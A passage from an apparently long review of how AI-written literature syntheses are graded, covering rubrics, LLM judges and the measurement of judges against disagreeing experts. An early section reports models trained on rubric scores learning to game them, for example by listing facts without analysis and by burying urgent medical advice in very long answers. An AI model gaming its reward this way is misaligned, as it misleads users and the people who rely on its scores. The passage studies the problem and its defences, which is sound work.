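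A rubric that leaves out the dispute can still cover the number of patients, the death rates and the citations, and judges will mark those fairly reliably. But two answers with opposite conclusions then get the same score, and an answer loses no points for treating its own side as settled. Filtering criteria by consensus can unintentionally produce such a rubric, because the disputed criteria are more likely to be removed.

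The best compromise is probably to make each part of a fair account a separate criterion, including the assumption behind any conclusion. This takes more work because an expert has to specify which explanations of the conflict are acceptable. A judge may also still pass an answer that lists explanations without using them.

### Training on rubric scores

Developers also use rubrics to train models through reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, a judge scores them against the rubric, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Any gap between the rubric and what experts want then matters more, because the model learns to write answers that the rubric rewards.

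Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions, then had three much stronger models compare its answers with the untrained version's. On medical questions, judges given the rubric preferred the trained model 85.8% of the time, while judges without it preferred the untrained model 78.4% of the time. On a seven-point scale, the judges without the rubric rated the trained model's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

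This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, while under 9% rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. It is easy to list facts an answer should include, but hard to foresee every way it could mislead. The training may still have brought some real benefit, since the model's score also rose on HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, but those rubrics mostly reward content too.

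*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar split with another small model, Qwen3-4B. Training on medical rubrics raised its HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on a separate set of physician-written criteria, not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. One of these criteria is whether an answer states clearly that the user needs emergency care. When a user wrote that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case.

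The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A model trained on the criterion "names both sides" could likewise learn to mention the opposing view without considering it.

Neither changing the weights nor limiting answer length helped. Grouping the same criteria, so that an answer got credit only if it met every criterion in a group, recovered about a third of the lost points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* therefore attributes the loss to adding up separate marks, which lets easy criteria make up for a missed important one. Mahmoud and colleagues instead attribute it to faults that the rubric doesn't mention. Both explanations may be right, since even the best grouping left the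 model well below its untrained score.

The effect also depends on the task and the judge. In writing tasks, judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model. In science, one judge preferred the trained model about 99% of the time, and another preferred the untrained one about 90% of the time. ResearchQA, the test closest to literature synthesis, takes its questions and rubrics from published surveys. Training raised the score there from 51.8 to 62.9, but that score also comes from a rubric, so it cannot show whether the answers improved in other ways.

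Lv and colleagues used their learned rubrics to train a deep-research system. Its score on a benchmark of research reports rose from 41.8 to 49.3, compared with 43.4 when GPT-5 wrote the rubrics. This suggests that criteria based on experts' preferences are a better training target, although judge models produced the benchmark scores.

None of these studies had experts compare answers from before and after training. The closest substitute is the physician-written criteria, but a language model graded the answers against those too. It is therefore unclear how much of a gain in rubric score experts would notice, or whether they would prefer the untrained model as often as the judges without a rubric did.

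Researchers are also trying to make rubrics harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the model cannot adapt to one fixed list. The paper measures exploitation by how far the training judge's scores exceed those of a stronger judge from a different model family. If both judges give high scores to long lists of viewpoints, though, this gap will not show that the model is using such lists to exploit the rubric.

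## Language models as judges of literature reviews

Many developers skip the rubric and ask a language model which of two literature reviews is better. This is cheap and can be used for any topic. But the developers don't specify how much weight to give evidence, structure and style, so the model's judgments are useful only if they match those of experts in the field.

### How a judge is set up

A judge's prompt contains the question, the text to grade and instructions for reaching a verdict. In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave their judge two reviews on the same topic and asked which one covered the relevant papers more completely, supported its claims better, organised earlier work more clearly, suggested more useful research and would be the better starting point for a researcher. For each question, the judge could answer "A", "B", "tie" or "both bad".

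A developer can also have the model score one review at a time. Ranking ten systems this way takes ten calls to the model per question, instead of 45 for comparing every pair. However, single scores don't distinguish well between good reports and better ones. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch RewardBench*, tried both methods on pairs of research reports that they had already ranked. Judges identified the better report about 25 percentage points more often when they saw both together. When judges scored reports separately, they mostly gave 80 or 85 out of 100, so many reports tied.

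When a language model compares two texts, their order can change its verdict. Careful developers therefore run each comparison in both orders, then average the two results or count a win only if the same text wins both times.

The Bradley–Terry model turns many such verdicts into one rating per system. It assumes that the chance of system A beating system B depends only on the difference between their ratings, and a program finds the ratings that best fit the results. On the usual scale,

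P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the ratings. Equal ratings mean even odds, and a lead of 200 points means that A should win about 76% of the time. If one system wins nearly every match, the model pushes the ratings very far apart, so the exact size of a huge gap means little. The ratings also hide disputes. If half of a panel always prefers A and the other half always prefers B, the two systems get equal ratings, just as they would if every expert were indifferent.

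### Position, length and style

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured position bias by swapping the order of two texts and counting how often a judge chose the same position both times. On AI-written systematic reviews, judges contradicted themselves this way on 21% to 56% of pairs. GPT-5.2 had the highest rate, slightly above the 50% expected from random choice. On creative writing, the rate ranged from 11% for Kimi-K2.6 to 79% for GPT-4o-mini.

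Judges can also overrate long answers that barely address the question. One question in the same benchmark was how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The answer ran to about 12,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly on general methods for simulating fields, with only a few sentences on the uncertain orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while human experts gave it 5.87. Judges' accuracy tended to fall as texts got longer in three of the six datasets, but there was no such trend in the other three.

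Ansari and colleagues found that judge models also tend to rank their own answers higher than other models rank them. A judge may even favor AI writing in general, which matters most when comparing an AI's text with a human expert's.

### Experts and a judge compare the same reviews

Zhao and colleagues collected the human judgements for this comparison. They had a language model extract a topic from each of more than 3,000 frequently cited surveys of AI research. Nine AI systems, all from 2025, wrote reviews, as did human experts. The researchers recruited 105 annotators who had written AI papers and matched them to topics they knew. For each judgement, an annotator saw two anonymous reviews side by side in random order and answered the five questions described above, with written reasons. Annotators could follow citations and search for papers. They made about 3,000 judgements, each with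 five verdicts.

The AI systems won 208 of 904 decisive matches (23%) against human drafts on overall usefulness as a starting point. The researchers then gave 500 of the comparisons to a judge model, Qwen3-235B, without showing it any expert verdicts. The table gives the ratings for overall usefulness.

| Source of the draft | Experts' rating | Experts' rank | Judge's rating | Judge's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
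| Human experts | 1,669 | 1 | 310 | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1,449 | 2 | 2,490 | 1 |
| Sonar Deep Research | 1,286 | 3 | 2,096 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,136 | 4 | 1,068 | 4 |
| Qwen Deep Research | 1,117 | 5 | 1,370 | 3 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 874 | 6 | 761 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 836 | 7 | 923 | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 799 | 8 | 521 | 7 |
| GLM 4.6 | 434 | 9 | 251 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 400 | 10 | 165 | 10 |

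The experts ranked the human drafts first, but the language model judge ranked them eighth. Zhao and colleagues think the judge mistakes the fluent style of AI text for quality. The judge also had less information than the experts, who could look up the cited papers.

The judge's ranking differs from the experts' almost entirely in where it places the human drafts. Without them, the two rankings of the nine AI systems are nearly the same (Spearman's rho = 0.97), except that the judge places Qwen Deep Research and Qwen3 235B one position higher each. The judge belongs to the same model family, so this could be self-preference, but two swaps between neighbours are weak evidence. A developer could therefore use this judge to rank AI systems by their average quality, but not to tell whether any of them writes as well as a human expert.

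The published ratings give a rho of 0.64 when the human drafts are included. Zhao and colleagues report 0.467, perhaps because they checked the judge against the experts' verdicts on only the 500 sampled comparisons.

The 23% win rate is out of date as a measure of AI reviews. Even in this study, systems built for the task did better than general ones. On a subset of topics, a program called Open Deep Research had a rating of 1,833 for overall usefulness, compared with 1,912 for the human drafts. That gap implies the program would win about 39% of its matches against the human drafts.

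None of the five questions covers whether a review describes disagreement fairly. Even so, an expert comparing two AI drafts on the brain's dopamine reward system marked one down for not explaining that there is "currently no unified explanation" of how the circuit works. This is a complaint about false consensus, but the expert had to record it under coverage of the literature. A judge that considers only the five questions could easily miss the same fault.

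### Why agreement between judges proves little

Zhao and colleagues also measured how often individual verdicts matched. The second judge in the last column of the table is DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Quality | Judge and experts | Two experts | Two judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the literature | 58.6% | 83.3% | 78.3% |
| Support for claims | 55.4% | 55.6% | 74.7% |
| Structure | 59.8% | 63.9% | 74.7% |
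| Research suggestions | 62.0% | 55.6% | 73.9% |
| Overall usefulness | 60.6% | 86.1% | 74.7% |

The judge got half credit whenever the expert chose "tie" or "both bad", so picking A or B at random would score 50% in the first column. According to the article's text, experts agreed with each other more than the judges did on structure and research suggestions, but its table, used here, shows the opposite.

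The two judges gave the same verdict about 75% of the time, although the first judge matched the experts only about 60% of the time. Suppose that the second judge also matches the experts 60% of the time and that each comparison has two possible verdicts. If the judges made their mistakes independently, they would agree on only 52% of comparisons:

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

If two judges match the experts on an average of 60% of comparisons and agree with each other on 75%, they must often make the same mistakes. Both would match the experts on 47.5% of comparisons, and both would contradict them on 27.5%. When the judges agreed, they would therefore match the experts 63% of the time (47.5/75), hardly better than one judge alone, because they have similar biases. High agreement between judges shows that a result is reproducible, but both could be rewarding the same polished style.

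The judge failed most clearly on coverage and overall usefulness, where two experts usually agreed with each other. On the other three qualities, the experts agreed with each other about as rarely as they agreed with the judge, so the judge's low agreement with them doesn't necessarily mean it is bad.

Zhao and colleagues describe coverage as the quality the judge assesses best, which is true when it ranks systems. On individual reviews, though, its agreement with experts about coverage was 25 points lower than the experts' agreement with each other. This may be partly because the annotators were free to search for missing papers.

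### Showing the judge what experts preferred

To bring the judge closer to the experts, Zhao and colleagues built LitJudge. It uses the same Qwen model but adds examples to the prompt for each comparison:

- up to three earlier comparisons in which the drafts had a similar structure, with the experts' verdicts
- up to three on similar topics, also with the experts' verdicts
- up to three research gaps from human-written drafts, chosen to be relevant but different from each other

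The examples with a similar structure are meant to help the model judge structure. Those on similar topics are meant to help it judge coverage and support for claims, and the research gaps are meant to help it judge research suggestions. The model needs no further training.

The rank correlation with the experts rose from 0.467 to 0.792 on overall usefulness. The largest gain was on research suggestions, from 0.430 to 0.842. The correlation on coverage barely changed, from 0.552 to 0.576. The researchers repeated the test with other models.

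| Judge model | Correlation without examples | Correlation with LitJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.467 | 0.792 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.636 | 0.673 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.770 | 0.952 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.809 | 0.976 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without examples did slightly better than Qwen with LitJudge, so the poor starting figure is partly due to choosing a weak judge. About half of the total gain came from having any examples at all, since giving Qwen the same number of randomly chosen examples raised its correlation to 0.634.

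The improvement may also be narrower than it looks. Most of the original disagreement was about the human drafts. If the judge had moved them from eighth place to first and changed nothing else, the correlation between the two published rankings would have risen from 0.64 to 0.98. LitJudge could therefore improve a lot just by favoring drafts that read like human ones. The research gaps in its prompt come only from human drafts, which makes this more likely. LitJudge also improved on the plain judge in a small biology study, from 0.59 to 0.88, but the human drafts ranked first there too. Testing it only on pairs of AI drafts would show whether it had become a better judge of synthesis.

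Zhao and colleagues warn that a judge trained on expert preferences may entrench them by favouring familiar review structures or fashionable research directions, which could discourage unusual but valuable work. They chose varied research gaps partly to reduce this risk, and recommend LitJudge for development and for sorting drafts, not as a replacement for expert review. The risk is greater in a disputed field because, if the experts behind the examples mostly belong to one camp, the judge can learn to treat that camp's account as good structure and sound coverage.

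### Judging by the wrong criteria

Liu and colleagues studied why model judges get comparisons wrong. Their benchmark has 331 sets of two to four research reports on the same question. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, scored the reports using the original benchmarks' criteria. Annotators with PhD-level training then ranked the reports, agreeing 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion. The researchers dropped the cases that were still unsettled.

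When comparing two reports, GPT-4.1 chose the better one 92% of the time, although it had been used to help score some of the reports at an early stage. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average across all the tasks, at 79%. Changing the order of the reports shifted accuracy by as much as 7 points.

The researchers read 52 wrong verdicts from three judges, chosen from cases that at least two of them got wrong. In 33 of these (63.5%), the judge relied on features outside the rubric. In four, it lacked the knowledge it needed. For example, Qwen3-235B dismissed the real box-office takings of the Chinese film *Nezha 2* as fabricated because it misread a Chinese unit for 100 million as a billion. In four others, the judge overlooked missing or invented sources, and in four more it mistook length or layout for depth.

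The 63.5% figure is weaker evidence against language-model judges than it first appears. Liu and colleagues suggest adding the rubric's points to the judge's prompt, which implies that the judges had been grading without them and had to infer the criteria.

The main example of this error also involves a dispute, over whether small language models learn to reason better through reinforcement learning or through distillation (training on a larger model's output). The reference scores favoured report A, with 10 of 18 points to report B's six. All three judges preferred B, which had newer sources and concrete results from reinforcement learning. Three of the rubric's nine items, worth six points in total, were for explaining why distillation works better, and A met all three while B met none. Without those items, B would win by six points to four out of 12. The benchmark counts the judges as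 wrong, but they may have made a reasonable choice that the rubric's author would not have made.

In June 2026, Chen and colleagues tested whether giving judges a rubric or a reference improves their accuracy. Their benchmark combines six datasets of long texts that people had already judged, including research reports, scientific surveys and systematic reviews. The texts average about 9,250 tokens. Eight judges (seven models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning) worked under four conditions: alone, with a rubric, with a reference text or answer, and with both. Their average accuracy was 56.4%, compared with 50% for choosing at random between two texts. The best combination, Qwen3-Max with a reference, reached 67.4%.

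Rubrics raised the judges' average accuracy from 55% to 71% on one set of research reports, but lowered it from 58% to 49% on the content of scientific surveys. References helped most where there was an answer to check. When judges had to decide whether a long piece of reasoning reached the correct final answer, a reference raised their accuracy from 55% to 82%. Overall, using a rubric and a reference together was no better than using a reference alone.

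The systematic reviews were nearly the hardest case for the judges. Eight graduate students with backgrounds in medicine or biology had compared AI-written reports on clinical questions and chosen the more insightful one. Across all conditions, the judges matched the students' combined verdict 49.8% of the time, which is no better than chance. Rubrics slightly lowered the judges' accuracy, and references made little difference. There were only 90 comparisons, and some may have been close calls for the students too. Still, the judges, who did well when a reference contained the right answer, did poorly when they had to decide which report showed a better understanding of the evidence.

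### When former editors prefer the AI text

A judge that prefers AI writing may be right. Experts have rated some AI translations above the human references, for example. King and Worthington (2026) tested this in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* using peer reviews, which are experts' comments on a draft paper. They used 124 papers from a Harvard service that pays outside experts to help authors improve drafts before submitting them to a journal. The 134 human reviews were unusually good. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

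Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers as the human reviewers, once with the instructions they had received and once with a special prompt and web search. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, compared the AI and human reviews. Dolan (2026) explains in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that GPT-5.5 judged every pair in both orders and credited a win only if the same review won both times. King and Worthington report that the AI review ranked higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, overall and in each of seven areas such as methods, weaknesses and sources.

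In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026), three former journal editors compared ten randomly chosen pairs of reviews without knowing that one in each pair was by an AI. They chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. The AI reviews made about a third as many incorrect claims about the papers as the human reviews, and cited no invented sources. Their advantage remained when the researchers compared reviews of similar length and when they had the human reviews rewritten in an AI style, so length and polish alone do not explain it.

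In the main comparison, the judge received only the two reviews, so it could not check whether their criticisms were right. When King and Worthington repeated the comparison with the full paper included, the AI review still won in at least 132 of 134 pairs.

The editors' verdicts are good evidence that the AI reviews were better in these cases, but weak evidence that GPT-5.5 can tell a good review from a bad one. Turner reports that GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review every time. A program that always chose the AI text would also have matched the editors on 26 of 30 judgements, and its kappa with them would be 0. To test the judge, researchers would need enough pairs in which editors preferred the human review, and the editors made only four such choices.

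Erz (2026) raises other objections in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*: nearly all the papers were quantitative, a language model had written the list of areas for comparison, and the editors may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects. An editor from another field can judge whether a review is clear and thorough, but may not notice that it misunderstands a technique. King and Worthington say the papers also included purely qualitative studies. Erz accepts that language models are excellent at reviewing papers.

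Other comparisons are less one-sided. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that GPT-5.2's full review matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer's on 48.6% of papers. King and Worthington cite two more studies from 2026. In one, on 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In the other, on 40 cardiology manuscripts, two editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. The studies used different models and human reviewers, so their results do not necessarily conflict.

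### From one paper to a whole literature

Reviewing a paper is similar to appraising each study, which is one step of a synthesis. King and Worthington's result makes it more plausible that a language model can find weaknesses in a trial that a good human reviewer would miss, and that experienced editors would value its comments. It also shows that a preference for AI text over expert writing doesn't by itself prove bias.

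Someone writing a synthesis must find the studies and decide which ones count, whereas a peer reviewer is given the paper. The writer must also weigh the weaknesses of different studies against each other. A peer review usually improves with each correct and useful criticism, because the author can address them one by one. But a reviewer could correctly describe every flaw in all 20 magnesium trials without helping the reader decide whether to trust the small trials or the very large one.

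Success also means something different in the two tasks. The Harvard reviews were meant to help authors improve their drafts, and King and Worthington did not measure whether the papers improved after revision. Turner notes that their results do not cover the other purpose of peer review, which is deciding what to publish. That decision is closer to judging a synthesis, because it requires an overall judgment of the strengths and weaknesses. The most similar task that Chen and colleagues tested was choosing the more insightful of two clinical reports. The judges did no better than chance, though GPT-5.5 was not among them.

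## Testing automated graders against experts who disagree

To test an automated grader, researchers have experts judge some of the same answers and calculate how often the grader agrees with them. Experts disagree with each other, so researchers don't expect a perfect match. Many accept a grader if it agrees with experts about as often as two experts agree.

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in AI systems, defends its judge model on the grounds that it agrees with human annotators about as often as they agree with each other. The judge matched the annotators on 86.7% of labels, and the annotators matched each other on 88.9%. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) makes the same argument for its judges, whose kappas with the human labels, from 0.77 to 0.84, lie within the range of the experts' kappas with each other. The people in both studies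 agreed well, but when experts often disagree, a much worse grader can meet the same standard.

### The four scores of ScholarQA-CS2

Hwang and colleagues tested the rule on ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark that several of them had helped to build. It has 200 questions from real users about computer science, half of them for development and half for testing. A deep-research system answers each question with a long cited report, and a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gives the report four scores:

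- answer recall, the share of the necessary points that the report covers
- answer relevance, the share of paragraphs that address the question
- citation recall and citation precision, which measure how well the cited sources support the claims

The overall score is the average of the four. A language model compiles the list of necessary points by merging candidates from several systems' reports. Five experts compared these pooled lists with lists drawn from a model's own knowledge and lists written by humans, on 25 questions. The pooled lists won 70% of their matches, the lists from a model's own knowledge won 40%, and the human-written lists won 28%. The experts were told to value coverage and comprehensiveness, which probably favoured the pooled lists. A pooled list also can't include a point that every system missed, such as an objection that few papers mention.

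None of the four scores measures whether a report describes a disagreement fairly, unless one of the necessary points happens to require it.

### Five experts and 600 comparisons

Hwang and colleagues hired five annotators through a freelancing platform, four with PhDs and one with a master's degree. For each question, an annotator read reports from three of six systems and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals by personal preference, with ties allowed. An annotator took 45 to 50 minutes per question. Each set of three reports gives three pairs, so the 200 questions produced 600 pairs, and two experts judged each pair. The grader's scores rarely tie exactly, so the researchers counted close scores as ties, with a cut-off that gave the grader about as many ties as the experts.

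Two experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of pairs, and the grader matched the experts on 51.6%. Both figures are further above chance than they look, because there are three possible verdicts. For example, if a fifth of verdicts were ties and the rest were split evenly between the other two options, two raters guessing in those proportions would agree 36% of the time (0.2² + 0.4² + 0.4²).

Often when the experts disagreed, one called a tie and the other picked a winner. Hwang and colleagues say that agreement rises to 82.9% if such pairs get half credit. That can't be quite right, since half credit on all the remaining 45% of pairs would add only 22.5 points. Full credit would fit the figure, and would mean that the experts chose opposite winners on about 17% of pairs.

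By the usual rule, a grader at 51.6% is nearly as good as an expert at 55.0%. It looks worse on the pairs where the two experts agreed, because it gave a different verdict on 38% of them. Some of that agreement will have been luck, but these are still the pairs with the least doubt about which report is better.

Averaging over many questions gave the following rankings.

| System | Experts' rank | Grader's rank |
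|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA | 1 | 1 |
| ScholarQA with a small fine-tuned model | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 3 | 5 |
| STORM | 4 | 4 |
| Elicit | 5 | 2 |
| Perplexity | 6 | 6 |

Hwang and colleagues report a rank correlation (Kendall's tau-b) of 0.40 for systems and 0.25 for single answers. With only six systems, 0.40 is weak evidence that the grader can rank them. The two rankings in the table put 11 of the 15 pairs of systems in the same order, and about 14% of random rankings would match at least that many.

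Three of the four reversed pairs involve Elicit. Without it, the correlation for systems rises to 0.70. The researchers had converted all the reports to one format, which may have made Elicit's harder for people to read. That is a reason to exclude Elicit, but excluding a system after seeing the results favors the grader.

Changing the judge model made little difference. Four other models, all from 2025, matched the experts on 51.5% to 57.1% of pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had the highest rate, matching the experts more often than they agreed with each other, but its correlation with them on single answers was only 0.31.

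### Experts judging answers to their own questions

Hwang and colleagues had assigned those questions at random, so an annotator could get one far from their speciality. In a second experiment, four annotators each chose five questions in or near their field, which gave 60 pairs. In a third, all five annotators wrote five questions each about topics they knew intimately, which gave 75 pairs.

The grader matched the overall preferences of these near-experts on 65.0% of pairs, and those of the experts who had written the questions on 57.3%. This gap of 7.7 points is smaller than its standard error of about 8 points, so it could easily be chance. The rank correlation on single answers fell further, from 0.50 with the near-experts to 0.25 with the question writers. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the grader judges more like a near-expert than like a specialist, which is plausible because a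 specialist may know of papers that a claim ought to cite. But the two experiments also used different questions, and one of the systems changed because the researchers had lost access to Elicit.

On answer relevance, the grader agreed with specialists on 54.7% of pairs and with near-experts on 43.3%. The researchers showed the experts 151 of their disagreements with the grader about relevance, with the grader's reasoning where available. Experts in both groups kept their original answer only 15% to 17% of the time. Near-experts more often switched to the grader's answer, while specialists more often called the difference subjective. Disagreement with an expert's first answer is therefore weak evidence that the grader was wrong, although some experts may have deferred too readily to a confident explanation.

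The annotators also valued different qualities. One tended to prefer the reports they had rated highest for relevance and coverage, while another put more weight on relevance and citation recall. The benchmark weights its four scores equally, which may not match any of the five experts' preferences.

### Why matching the experts is a weak test

Suppose that experts compare pairs of syntheses, with no ties, and that each expert independently sides with the majority of the field on 70% of pairs. Two experts agree when both side with the majority or both side against it:

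0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58

A grader that finds the majority view on 80% of pairs agrees with a single expert on 62%:

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62

The grader agrees with experts more often than they agree with each other, even though it differs from the majority on one pair in five. Those errors may all be of one kind. If 20 of every 100 pairs contrast a synthesis that reports a dispute with one that leaves it out, the grader could choose the wrong one every time, get the other 80 pairs right and still score 62% for agreement with experts.

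The rule is stricter when experts agree more. If the same assumptions held for *EUDAIMONIA*, annotators who agree on 88.9% of labels would each choose the majority label about 94% of the time. A judge that agrees with them on 86.7% would choose it about 92% of the time, which is good enough for many purposes.

Comparing the grader with a larger panel also helps. In the 70% example, the majority vote of nine experts would match the field's majority on about 90% of pairs. The grader would agree with this panel on 74% of pairs, closer to its true accuracy of 80%.

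But a larger panel doesn't reveal why the experts disagree. Suppose instead that 70% of the experts belong to one camp and 30% to another, and that the camps always prefer opposite syntheses. Two random experts would again agree 58% of the time. In the first case, the experts apply a shared standard noisily, while in the second, each camp consistently applies its own. Researchers could distinguish these cases by having each expert judge some pairs twice. Experts who chose afresh each time would repeat their own verdict on 58% of pairs, while members of a camp would always repeat it.

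*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example of a judge passing the usual test. In the study, from the company Sovrano AI, 47 experts wrote business problems and graded six models' answers. Two experts' rankings of the answers to the same problem had an average Kendall's tau of 0.34, while the judge model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, had an average of 0.47 with individual experts.

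Arnal and colleagues reject the conclusion that the judge represents expert opinion better than an expert does, because the judge exaggerates the differences between models. On a five-point scale, the experts' average scores for the six models ranged from 3.04 to 4.14, while the judge's ranged from 2.72 to 4.54. Arnal and colleagues attribute the judge's higher correlation to this wider spread.

A wider spread alone can't raise Kendall's tau, because tau depends only on the order. However, a judge that put the strongest models first on nearly every problem could agree well with most experts while missing the cases where a weaker model wrote the better answer. The study tested only one judge, on problems about business decisions, so it shows that this can happen but not how often with literature syntheses.

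Judge models can also agree with each other without agreeing with people, as they did in LitReview Arena. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people and three judge models scored AI-written legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. On comprehensiveness, Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement similar to kappa) was 0.41 among the judge models and only 0.09 among the people. Each judge model's correlation with the average human score was between 0.16 and 0.33.

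The paper concludes that the judges share a pattern that differs from human judgment, and warns against replacing people with them. That is a sensible warning, but the low correlations partly reflect the human scores. If raters have a reliability of r, the average of k raters has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With a correlation of about 0.09 between individual raters, the average score of three raters has a reliability of about 0.23. Even a perfect grader would be expected to correlate with that average at only about 0.48, the square root of 0.23. An automated judge with a correlation of 0.33 is therefore better than that figure suggests, but the study would need more human raters to show how much better.

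### Why expert agreement differs between studies

Hwang and colleagues compared their results with those of other benchmarks for research reports. The table gives the percentages they collected from benchmarks that use pairwise preferences and adds LitReview Arena's figures for overall usefulness.

| Benchmark | Systems compared | Two experts agree | Grader agrees with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
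| ScholarQA-CS2 | 6 | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| OpenScholar | 3 | 68% | 50% |
| DeepResearch Bench | 4 | 68.4% | 71.3% |
| DeepResearch-ReportEval | 4 | – | 61.1% |
| ResearchQA | 3 | 84% | 75% |
| LitReview Arena | 10 | 86.1% | 60.6% |

Another benchmark, DeepResearchGym, compared seven systems and reported agreement as kappa instead, which was 0.87 between experts and 0.72 between the grader and the experts. These figures don't show which benchmark has the best grader, because the studies used different systems, questions and experts.

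Hwang and colleagues measured the effect of the choice of systems by recalculating agreement for subsets of their own six.

| Systems compared | Two experts agree | Grader agrees with experts |
|---|---|---|
| The two best | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| One strong, one middling and one weak | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| The best and the worst | 73.1% | 83.7% |

The same grader fails the usual test on the two best systems but passes it easily on the best and the worst. Researchers could therefore make a grader look as good as an expert by including a few poor systems. A developer who wants to know whether a new version is slightly better than the last needs the figure for similar systems, which is the lowest in the table.

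Differences in quality probably also explain part of the 86.1% agreement in LitReview Arena. Zhao and colleagues compared drafts from ten sources. In 37 of the 45 possible pairings, the sources' ratings differ by more than 200 points, so the higher-rated source should win at least 76% of decisive matches. Experts will often agree about such pairs even if they have different standards.

The treatment of ties may explain much of the rest. Hwang and colleagues count a one-sided tie as a disagreement, and their looser count of 82.9% is close to 86.1%. If Zhao and colleagues gave half credit for one-sided ties between experts, as they did when testing their judge, the experts in the two studies may have agreed about equally often.

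Zhao and colleagues also matched topics to annotators more carefully. They assigned the comparisons using a questionnaire that asked annotators about their research areas, their publications and at least five papers they knew well. All the annotators received the same instructions, which included good and bad examples and warned them not to reward fluent prose or a long list of citations. Hwang and colleagues instead asked annotators for their own preferences. Shared instructions can raise agreement by making people apply the same convention, as they did for the students whom da Costa and colleagues trained to rate bias.

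The 86.1% agreement between experts on overall usefulness may also be imprecise. All five published figures for expert agreement match fractions of 36 (for example, 31/36 for overall usefulness and 20/36 for support for claims), so they may rest on only about 36 comparisons. If so, the true figure for overall usefulness could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 94%.

### Ranking systems and grading single answers

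A grader that is poor at judging single answers can still rank systems correctly. Suppose that system A gives the better answer on 70% of questions and system B on the other 30%. A grader picks the better answer only 60% of the time, with errors unrelated to which system wrote it. It will choose A's answer on 54% of questions on average:

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54

With 200 questions, the grader will rank A first about 87% of the time. With 1,000 questions, it will do so more than 99% of the time, because the random errors largely cancel out.

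Experts' random errors also cancel out. In the study by Arnal and colleagues, individual experts often disagreed, but the averages over 413 problems clearly separated each model from the next. The ten strictest and ten most lenient experts ranked the models nearly the same way, except that the strictest group did not separate the top two.

Adding more questions doesn't help if the grader's errors favour one system. Running the LitReview Arena judge on ten times as many drafts would only make its low ranking of human writing more precise. In a disputed field, a grader that scores confident conclusions higher would similarly favour the system that most understates disagreement.

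Hwang and colleagues recommend using overall preferences only to validate rankings of systems. Someone who wants to know whether a particular report is reliable needs a grader that works on single answers, and so does a developer who uses scores to train a model, since training rewards individual answers.

### Checking one quality at a time

An expert's overall preference combines many qualities, so it is a poor standard for a score that measures only one. A grader might measure coverage perfectly and still disagree with an expert who cares mainly about citations. Hwang and colleagues therefore also asked the near-experts and specialists in their experiments to rate each quality separately. The table shows how often each of the grader's scores matched the experts' overall preferences and how often it matched their ratings of the same quality.

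| Grader's score | Near-experts: overall preference | Near-experts: same quality | Specialists: overall preference | Specialists: same quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Answer recall | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |

Answer recall looks useless when compared with overall preferences, but it agrees fairly well with experts' own ratings of coverage. Citation precision hardly changes.

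Some of the remaining disagreement about citations arose because the experts and the grader each chose which claims to check. Hwang and colleagues then had 15 researchers assess the same 80 claims as the grader. The researchers agreed with the grader on 69% of judgments about whether the sources fully supported a claim, and on 75% of judgments about whether a citation helped. In 85% of the disagreements, the grader accepted support that the researchers rejected. Developers can correct for this leniency once they know about it, for instance by requiring stronger evidence, but an overall preference would not have revealed it.

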